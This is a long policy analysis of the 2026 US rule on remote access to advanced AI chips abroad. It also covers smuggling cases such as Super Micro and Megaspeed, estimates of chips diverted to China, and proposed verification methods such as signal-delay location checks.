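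The preference for American companies makes more sense as a way to enforce the rules than as a judgment about those companies' customers. Officials can subpoena a parent company in Seattle more easily than one in Kuala Lumpur, and they can see from the monthly reports where the chips went. But a smuggler could try to qualify by setting up an American parent company, so sellers should check that a claimed headquarters has real managers and a real business.

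The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules. This gives the five governments, and others, a reason to investigate suspicious buyers themselves.

### Did BIS have the authority?

For years BIS had told companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

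BIS now calls its control on data centers "a logical extension of existing controls". Sellers already needed a license to ship advanced chips to companies from restricted countries, wherever those companies were located, and BIS argues that those companies should not be able to get the same computing power by renting it. This is a good argument for the policy, but it doesn't show that Congress gave BIS the authority to adopt it.

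The legal case is strongest for the seller's duty. BIS has required licenses based on a known end use since at least 1991, when it did so for goods used in weapons programs. Section 744.24 similarly regulates the shipment of a chip, and the rental matters only as the chip's end use. BIS could argue that it has not changed its earlier advice, because it never told sellers they could ignore how a data center would use their hardware.

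The case is weaker when the chips are already installed and a foreign operator signs a new customer. BIS relies on its definition of a transfer, which includes a change of end use. But no hardware moves, and the operator only provides the service that BIS had described as outside the EAR. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and doubts that the act clearly supports every part of it.

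BIS went further still by reinterpreting a rule from 2023. Section 744.23 required a license for advanced chips destined "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now reads this, according to WilmerHale, as covering a data center if such a company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of the data center's computing power. The new threshold and this older control can give different answers, as these examples of a data center renting H100s to one Beijing company show:

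| H100s in the data center | H100s the company rents | Share | TPP the company can use | Which control applies, on BIS's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 6,332,800 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9,499,200 | The 2023 control |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15,832,000 | The 2026 control |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 67% | 15,832,000 | Both |

A seller can't assume, then, that a small data center is safe because it falls below 12,000,000 TPP.

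BIS's reading of the 2023 rule is reasonable if an investor builds a data center in Malaysia and leases all of it to one Chinese company for ten years, since it is natural to say that the chips were for that company. The reading is strained if the company leases only about 51 percent, because the 2023 wording gave sellers no percentage to go by. National Law Review also notes that the wording did not expressly mention delivering computing power.

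BIS's conduct also counts against it. If the 2023 rule already required a license whenever such a company was the main remote user, BIS would probably have said so in its May 2025 policy statement on cloud companies.

The dispute matters because the new reading could turn past deals into violations. BIS states that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Disclosing may earn a company a lighter penalty, but the company would be admitting that it broke a rule it may believe didn't exist. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deals "contestable", and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything. Criminal charges seem unlikely for deals made openly in reliance on BIS's advice, because a criminal violation generally has to be willful. A civil case is a more realistic threat, since it would depend on whether the company knew who the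 main user would be.

The rule's origins are also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Companies may find it harder to predict how BIS officials will interpret provisions that others drafted, though the rule's origins don't make it invalid.

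### The Remote Access Security Act

Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. It would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change.

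BIS's support for the bill is awkward for the agency but not decisive. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, so that they don't have to defend it in court. But a company challenging the rule would surely cite that support and the advisory opinions.

An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House passed a revised version on January 12, 2026. Sponsors and cosponsors of the Senate version include Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Even so, industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving American officials sweeping power over a service that crosses borders. The bill had not become law as of November 18, according to WilmerHale.

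### What the rule leaves out

The most important omission is computing power inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so National Law Review concludes that it does not cover chips in an American data center. The Beijing company whose Norwegian host needs a license for 1,000 H100s could rent the same number in Virginia without triggering this rule. Older restrictions would still apply if the American operator knew it was supporting a weapons program or military intelligence.

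Officials can investigate an operator in Virginia much more easily than one in Norway, so the rule's gap for domestic data centers may be less dangerous than it looks. But the rule gives a chip seller no reason to ask a domestic data center about its tenants, and it doesn't require the data center to find out who they are.

A customer could also stay below the threshold by splitting its rentals among several operators. Ten unconnected operators could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, which would then have more than nine times the threshold. Each operator might check its customer thoroughly and still not learn about the other nine. Scattered chips are much less useful for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running many copies of a trained model.

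BIS can regulate some of these arrangements by informing a company that a particular shipment needs a license, but it has to discover them first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* explains that the Remote Access Security Act aims to extend export controls to certain foreign uses of data centers in the United States. BIS would still have to write the rules if the bill became law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

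## How well do customer checks stop diversion?

Sellers' customer checks have clearly not stopped people from smuggling chips into China. A Chinese company that can't rent enough computing power abroad may still be able to buy smuggled chips. It is harder to say how large this trade is, or how much larger it would be without the checks.

### How many chips have reached China?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, modeled two smuggling routes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In the first, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in various countries and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company outside China, order many chips directly from server makers or chip designers, and pass on some of them. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies,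 a range of plausible values, then repeatedly sampled from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals of smuggled chips. As a rough cross-check, they found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers considered this data unreliable.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates the size of the trade in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and journalists had described as diverted or missing. These came to about 282,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that converts faster and slower chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases accounted for nearly 90 percent of the total.

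Epoch AI then discounted the allegations, since some may be false, and scaled the result up to allow for unnoticed smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and outsiders detect a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's central guess, the true total is 600,000. The total would be under 190,000 if they detect 80 percent, and 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent. The central guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling.

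Epoch AI also estimated sales within China by multiplying the number of dealers there by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips per year. This gave a somewhat higher total, and Epoch AI combined the two results. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, made a third estimate by extending the CNAS figure into 2025.

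| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI reused CNAS's assumptions about dealers.

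Trade statistics offer more independent evidence because they don't depend on a guess about detection. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At an assumed $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 85,000 H100s. Customs figures can differ for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, but the gap is large.

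Epoch AI's central estimate is that diverted chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Sellers could therefore have judged the great majority of their customers correctly and still let through enough chips to add substantially to China's computing power.

### Super Micro: audits of servers that had already left

The largest American case concerns servers made by Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged co-founder and board member Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the general manager of the company's Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert the servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company posed as the end user and bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.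 At least $510 million of these allegedly went to China in about three weeks in spring 2025.

Most of this is still alleged. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and should go to trial in 2027, and the Taiwan manager remains a fugitive. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* in The Indian Express. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

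Super Micro's compliance staff did much of what BIS recommends. They put shipments on hold as the customer's purchases grew, and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The defendants allegedly got the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to make it look as if the customer had enough data center space. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the customer's premises in August 2025. Prosecutors say the inspectors saw non-working replicas and the real machines were already in China.

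If the allegations are true, the staff noticed the right red flag but got unreliable answers, because people senior enough to overrule them were helping the customer respond. IBM had the same weakness in the 1990s, when its headquarters relied on what its Moscow subsidiary said about a buyer.

A review of past sales didn't expose the alleged scheme either. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that a 2024 board inquiry examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of evasion, though the scheme was allegedly already running. After the indictment, a second inquiry found no evidence that current senior managers had known of any diversion. But Supermicro (2026) announced that it had disciplined or dismissed employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct.

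Replicas were also in place for a U.S. Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, and prosecutors say Sun and a broker had put serial-number labels on some of them. It isn't clear that the officials were fooled, since the indictment followed three months later.

### Hao Global: a signed promise from a dormant company

The facts are better established in a Texas case because the buyer pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Hsu acknowledged in writing that exporting the chips from the United States required a license, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. He then sent them abroad with false shipping papers, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China.

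Hao Global had been inactive until the purchases began, and it operated from a vacant office. A visit or a request for past accounts would probably have raised serious doubts. A supplier that checked only the date of incorporation, 2014, would have found a ten-year-old company.

The source of the money was another clue, though the supplier may not have been able to see it. More than $50 million came from companies and people with ties to China, including a Hong Kong logistics firm, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). If those transfers went into Hao Global's own account first, the supplier would have seen only payments from a Texas company. Hao Global's bank would have been better placed to ask where the money came from.

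The government stopped some of the chips. Commerce agents intercepted a shipment of 32 in Atlanta in February 2025, and investigators later seized others.

### Aperia: false statements to three suppliers

Singapore has charged five people and six companies over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Executives of the Aperia group of companies allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Separately, a man named Li Ming allegedly told Super Micro that his company would hold the servers and lease them out. The sums involved came to about $390 million, according to CNA's *More investigations needed for 3 men accused of fraud*.

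The suppliers had asked about the end user and onward transfers, and prosecutors say the answers they received were false. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that Aperia sold 917 servers to two other companies in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Aperia allegedly continued to make false statements to suppliers until February 2025. A supplier that had asked to see the servers from an earlier order before filling the next one might have discovered that they were gone.

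An anonymous tip, not a supplier's check, started the investigation. The servers went to Malaysia, and officials said in March 2025 that they did not know whether the machines had gone further. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

The suppliers' questions did help prosecutors in Singapore, which doesn't enforce American export controls but does punish fraud. Prosecutors there charged the false end-user statements as fraud on the suppliers. A signed certification may not stop a dishonest buyer, but it can give prosecutors in another country an offense to charge.

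### Megaspeed: a warning that few sellers received

According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have been in storage or at another site Nvidia did not visit, so the difference does not prove smuggling. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and no court has found that it diverted chips.

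BIS opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. American officials also inspected Megaspeed that month. BIS did not add it to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, about 17 months later, citing a "significant risk" of diversion.

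During those months, other sellers had no public warning. ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips* (2026) cites American press reports that Megaspeed's purchases for Malaysia totaled more than $800 million between July 2025 and February 2026. If that is right, some sellers either did not know that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, did not care, or were filling older orders. BIS may have hoped to keep its investigation quiet, but its silence left honest suppliers to judge the buyer without information the government had. Exporters had made a similar complaint in the early 1990s.

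### Why honest sellers miss diversion

A seller may run several checks that all rely on evidence from the customer, such as its lease, end-use certification, tenant list and photographs of its servers. If the customer is lying, these documents will probably still be consistent, because the same people prepared them. The checks are more useful when the evidence comes from someone with no stake in the sale, such as a landlord the seller found independently.

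A smuggler can also set up a real data center, pass an inspection, and only then divert some of the chips. CNAS assumed that the larger front companies do something like this.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because they underestimate how well several tactics work together. It proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, so that fewer parties can tamper with a delivery. These measures would do little to stop a customer from diverting chips after they arrive.

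### Why some sellers have little reason to look

Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and most of that premium goes to the smugglers. But a supplier that knows nothing about the smuggling still makes its ordinary profit on the sale, and it may lose the order to a competitor if it asks awkward questions.

The possible penalties are large enough to outweigh this in theory. A server maker that earns 10 percent on a $30 million order gains $3 million and risks a civil penalty of up to $60 million, so even a one-in-twenty chance of the full penalty would cancel the expected gain. The actual chance may be much lower. BIS has to discover the diversion and, for many sales in Southeast Asia before November 2026, would have had to show that the seller knew about it. In the four cases above, prosecutors have charged people and companies for lying,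 smuggling or handling the proceeds, but they have not charged any supplier for asking its customers too few questions.

Better guidance on red flags will not help if the seller is taking part in the scheme. Prosecutors in Florida allege that a company called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a real estate deal, bought advanced processors for buyers in China. Its orders should have looked suspicious to anyone, but one of the people charged was a vendor who supplied it (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

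Incentives also differ within a company. Sales staff earn their living from orders, while compliance staff can mostly only delay or refuse them, so it matters who can overrule a hold. In Super Micro's case, the company said its compliance staff had acted in good faith, and the employees it disciplined worked in other departments.

### Nvidia's position and its critics

For years, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. He argued that the company's largest systems weigh nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack, as HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* recounts. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since responded to prosecutions by calling diversion "a losing proposition across the board", because it provides no service or support for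 diverted systems, and by describing enforcement as "rigorous and effective". Nvidia also says its work with law enforcement has led to prosecutions.

Refusing to repair diverted chips must hurt their buyers somewhat, but many pay well above the normal price anyway, which suggests they expect the chips to be useful. The argument that size makes diversion hard to hide is weaker. A finished data center is hard to hide, but smugglers can move servers before installation, and an eight-chip server fits in a crate.

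Nvidia staff visit some customers. A broker told The Information, a technology news outlet, that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts that order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. If the broker's account is true, the inspection did not stop the sale.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Huang's denials "were contradicted by reporting available", according to 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and tried to prevent leaks. He asked shortly after Huang resigned, having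 acknowledged extramarital affairs, which press reports linked to a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on the day BIS listed Megaspeed.

Nvidia deserves some credit for cutting off Megaspeed long before BIS acted publicly, though only after investigators had asked for its records. In November 2026, it created a board committee on export compliance and announced a compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board. Reporting directly to the board could help the officer if a senior executive tries to overrule them.

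### What BIS can check

CNAS put BIS's total budget at $191 million in 2025, when the White House was asking Congress for $313 million. About $55 million of the $191 million went to enforcement, which had to cover every kind of controlled good, including those under the large new restrictions on Russia. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported cases alone.

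BIS has too little money to visit every overseas buyer of AI servers. CNAS argues that more enforcement would pay for itself, since the penalties from one large case could exceed BIS's annual budget. CNAS also recommended rewarding whistleblowers. The Aperia case supports that idea, since one anonymous tip led to charges involving hundreds of millions of dollars.

Money may not be the only constraint. According to The Korea Times, the Commerce Department had not added anyone to the Entity List for more than a year before it listed Megaspeed. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts demanded an explanation for the delay.

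### Singapore and Malaysia

American officials need the host government's cooperation to inspect a server in Singapore or Malaysia. Both countries say they don't enforce other countries' export controls, but they have begun to help.

Singapore's government can monitor only part of the trade. A minister told Parliament in February 2025 that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, but that chips physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Most of the other goods billed there went straight to other countries. The government tracks how data centers in Singapore use their chips and offers to arrange American inspections. It has asked the United States and Malaysia for information about goods that are now elsewhere, but Prime Minister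 Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the United States had not supplied everything Singapore wanted.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Importing them still requires no permit, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Officials visit data centers, including sites that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate uses, but stress that a visit does not clear a company of wrongdoing. In November 2026, the trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

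The disclosure plan could help more than the permit, because a smuggler who labels servers as something else won't apply for a permit. If officials know how many processors a company imported, they can ask to see them and compare the company's electricity use with what the processors should consume. The $3.2 billion gap in the trade figures doesn't show whether the permit has failed, because most of the period it covers came before Malaysia introduced the permit.

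### Why nobody can measure the checks directly

A smuggler who fails a customer check usually leaves without further trouble, and the seller generally has no duty to report the declined order, so BIS has no count of refused sales. Even a full count would not show how much diversion the checks prevented, because a refused smuggler may have bought the same servers from a less careful competitor.

The number of prosecutions is no better a measure, because it rises both when smuggling increases and when investigators work harder. The premium on smuggled chips is a little more informative. Dealers in China could not charge up to twice the normal price if the chips were easy to get, so something is making smuggling costly. But the premium also reflects the risk of prosecution, the cost of shipping through several countries, and worldwide demand for AI chips, and nobody has worked out how much of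 it comes from sellers' customer checks.

Recent policy changes will make it hard to tell over the next few years whether better customer checks have reduced smuggling. The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee licensing data reported by HeadTopics. Buyers who can get chips legally have less reason to pay smugglers. Smuggling could also fall because most sales to Malaysia and Singapore have needed a license since November 2026.

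## What could confirm a buyer's answers?

Someone who plans to divert servers can fill in BIS's model questionnaire as well as an honest buyer can. To detect false answers, a seller or official needs evidence that the buyer didn't prepare. In their September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald describe ten ways to get such evidence, and they think all ten could be running within about a year.

| Method | What someone checks | Rated effectiveness |
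|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer review | Who owns and runs the buyer | Medium |
| Audit of the seller's review | Whether the seller really did its checks | Medium |
| Comparison with the buyer's business | Whether the declared use makes sense | Low |
| Document tracing | Whether a sample of chips moved as declared | Low |
| On-site inspection | Which machines are at the site | High |
| Fixed cameras | The same, from a distance | Medium |
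| Guided video tour | The same, with staff carrying the camera | Medium |
| Random return request | Whether the owner can produce a particular chip | High |
| Signal delay | How far a chip is from a known server | High |
| Audit of rented computing power | How much each tenant uses | Medium |

The ratings are based on the researchers' judgment, not tests, and include a price only for signal delay. BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could do most of the checks, but BIS would first have to set up a system for accrediting auditors.

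### A fuller review of the buyer

Sellers commonly ask a new customer for its address, date of incorporation and financial statements. For high-risk sales, which BIS would define using its red flags, Avellar and Grunewald want the seller to also identify the buyer's parent companies, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it), with the size of each owner's share. The buyer would state what it will use the chips for and where it will run them, and certify that it intends no military use.

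The seller or an auditor would then check all these names against the government's lists. Commercial services that collect corporate filings can do much of this automatically, and may show that a supposedly independent buyer belongs to a company on one of those lists. Finally, the seller would file a form with BIS attesting that it had screened the customer, verified the owners and resolved any red flags.

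The attestation would be the biggest change from current practice, because sellers usually keep their customer files to themselves unless they apply for a license. A compliance officer who had to sign a statement for the government would have good reason to resist pressure from sales. BIS could also notice when several sellers were supplying the same unfamiliar company.

This review would probably have exposed a dormant company like Hao Global, but it might have done little to uncover the false statements alleged in the Aperia case. A smuggler can also find someone respectable to hold the shares, and the commercial databases have gaps. The review ends when the seller ships, so it can't detect a later resale.

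An auditor could check whether sellers had done these reviews properly. BIS's computers would compare the attestations with license and shipping records, and flag any large customer for which no seller had filed an attestation. These checks should catch a lazy seller. But in the Super Micro case the defendants allegedly found a "friendly" auditor, so the value of an audit would depend heavily on who chose and paid the auditor.

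The other two paper checks are weaker. An auditor could compare the buyer's declared use with its registry filings and annual reports, which would have raised obvious doubts about a real estate company buying AI processors. That comparison would not catch a smuggler who set up a cloud company, since cloud companies are expected to buy many chips. An auditor could also trace a random sample of chips through invoices, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts. The carrier's data is the most useful because the buyer doesn't write it, but the chips become hard to trace once a foreign reseller owns them.

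### Looking for the machines

An inspector who visits a data center counts the chips and compares a sample of serial numbers with the records. This assumes good records exist. BIS knows from export filings what a company has received, but its recordkeeping rules don't require the company to log what it still has. The 2024 program for approved data centers did require such logs, but BIS has since abolished it. Even without a list of serial numbers, an inspector can notice that a building is too small for the chips its owner has bought.

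Avellar and Grunewald give on-site inspections their top rating, which seems generous after the Super Micro indictment. One defendant allegedly set up replica servers and posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm while the inspectors were there. The researchers recommend collecting the names and credentials of the company's representatives beforehand, checking the labels for tampering, and confirming that the machines work. A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity with the cryptographic key stored inside it, which a replica couldn't do.

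Inspections are slow and labor-intensive. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice its 2025 budget, but the researchers don't think even that would be enough.

Video is cheaper than a visit. Fixed cameras could watch the racks continuously, each within view of another so that nobody could tamper with one unseen. Where that isn't practical, an employee could carry a camera around while an auditor gave unpredictable instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. These instructions also make it harder, though not impossible, to substitute AI-generated video. Replicas would probably have fooled a video tour more easily than they fooled a visit.

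Under the more unusual proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office for inspection. Checking a small number of chips can reveal a lot about a large site. If a data center had secretly sold a tenth of its chips, 20 requests would have an 88 percent chance of naming at least one missing chip.

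The owner would lose little working time. A study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing center found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year anyway because of failures. BIS could also lend replacements. The embassies would have more to do, since they would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a chip with a swapped serial number. A smuggler might try to fly the right chip back in time, but would first have to find out which Chinese customer had it and get it back.

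For these requests, BIS would need a registry of serial numbers and owners, which it doesn't have. A registry would also help with suspicious repair requests. If one came from Shenzhen, BIS could use the serial number to find the last declared owner. But a dishonest owner won't register a resale, and foreign resellers may not report theirs without pressure from their own governments, so the registry would mostly help inspectors decide whom to question.

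### Measuring distance by signal delay

It would be cheaper still if the chips could report from where they are. In the method that IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found most promising, a "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to a chip over the internet. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where Grunewald works.) The chip signs its reply with its own key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

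maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a data center in Kuala Lumpur has bought a chip, and a landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a message and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later. The chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometers from Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometers.

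A slow reply is less informative. If a reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers, which includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that indirect routes and congestion also cause delays, and suggests combining measurements from several landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research indicating that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

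Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighboring data centers.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost less than $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper annual figure would buy about 42 eight-chip servers at an assumed $300,000 each. CSET also found this method more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommended combining it with a small number of inspections.

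In the Super Micro case, the replicas could not have responded to a landmark, and the real servers, if they were in China, could not have responded fast enough. But a smuggler could keep the real servers offline. Chips in transit or storage don't respond either, so somebody has to ask about every chip that stops responding. A chip in Norway would also pass the check even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

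An owner can always delay a reply to hide a chip's location, but a delay never makes the chip look closer. An owner with a faster private connection could make it look closer if officials estimate distance from typical internet speeds. An attacker could also take over a landmark, or copy the chip's key and answer from somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each processor by small physical differences instead of a key. They re-identified up to 100 percent of processors, but only in small-scale tests.

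### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional program that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia now calls the service Fleet Intelligence and says it monitors more than 100,000 data center processors. Owners can also use it to monitor power use and detect hardware faults or tampering with a processor's built-in software, so honest operators have their own reasons to install it.

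On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI processors, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool would let customers prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS auditors. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also continue its site visits after shipment.

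Nvidia didn't say when the requirement starts, which models it covers, or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. Voltgrid News relays a report that the signed identity checks work only on Blackwell processors, such as the B200 and B300, and the newer Vera Rubin generation. If so, the strongest part of the system doesn't cover the H100s and H200s in several of the smuggling cases.

Without signed replies, location evidence is much weaker. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 processors at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava warned that the processors could be elsewhere, because owners can route their traffic through another country.

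### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some check of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a House version 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but as of December 4 it hadn't passed this one.

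Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism need not be in the chip. Signal delay would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits or inventories. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that the department could accept companies' existing security practices and waive some requirements if they hurt American competitiveness. How much the act changes would therefore depend on the department's choices.

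The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner with enough notice could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The criticism is fair, and the Commerce Department could address it by requiring in its rules that inspections happen at short notice.

### Objections from industry and buyers

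In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, the company's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. The staff put nothing in writing. Since Nvidia now plans to require its own version, the objection is hard to sustain for newer processors.

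Security is a more serious worry. China's internet regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors (hidden ways into a customer's systems), and Nvidia denies it. A bare reply to a landmark reveals nothing about the customer's work. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily each processor is working, although Converge Digest notes that Nvidia has published the code of the program customers install, so they can check what it sends. Lava's discovery of the B300s is a reason for caution, because it relied on a different Nvidia monitoring tool that owners had left open to the internet, and Lava also found a flaw that let outsiders crash that tool.

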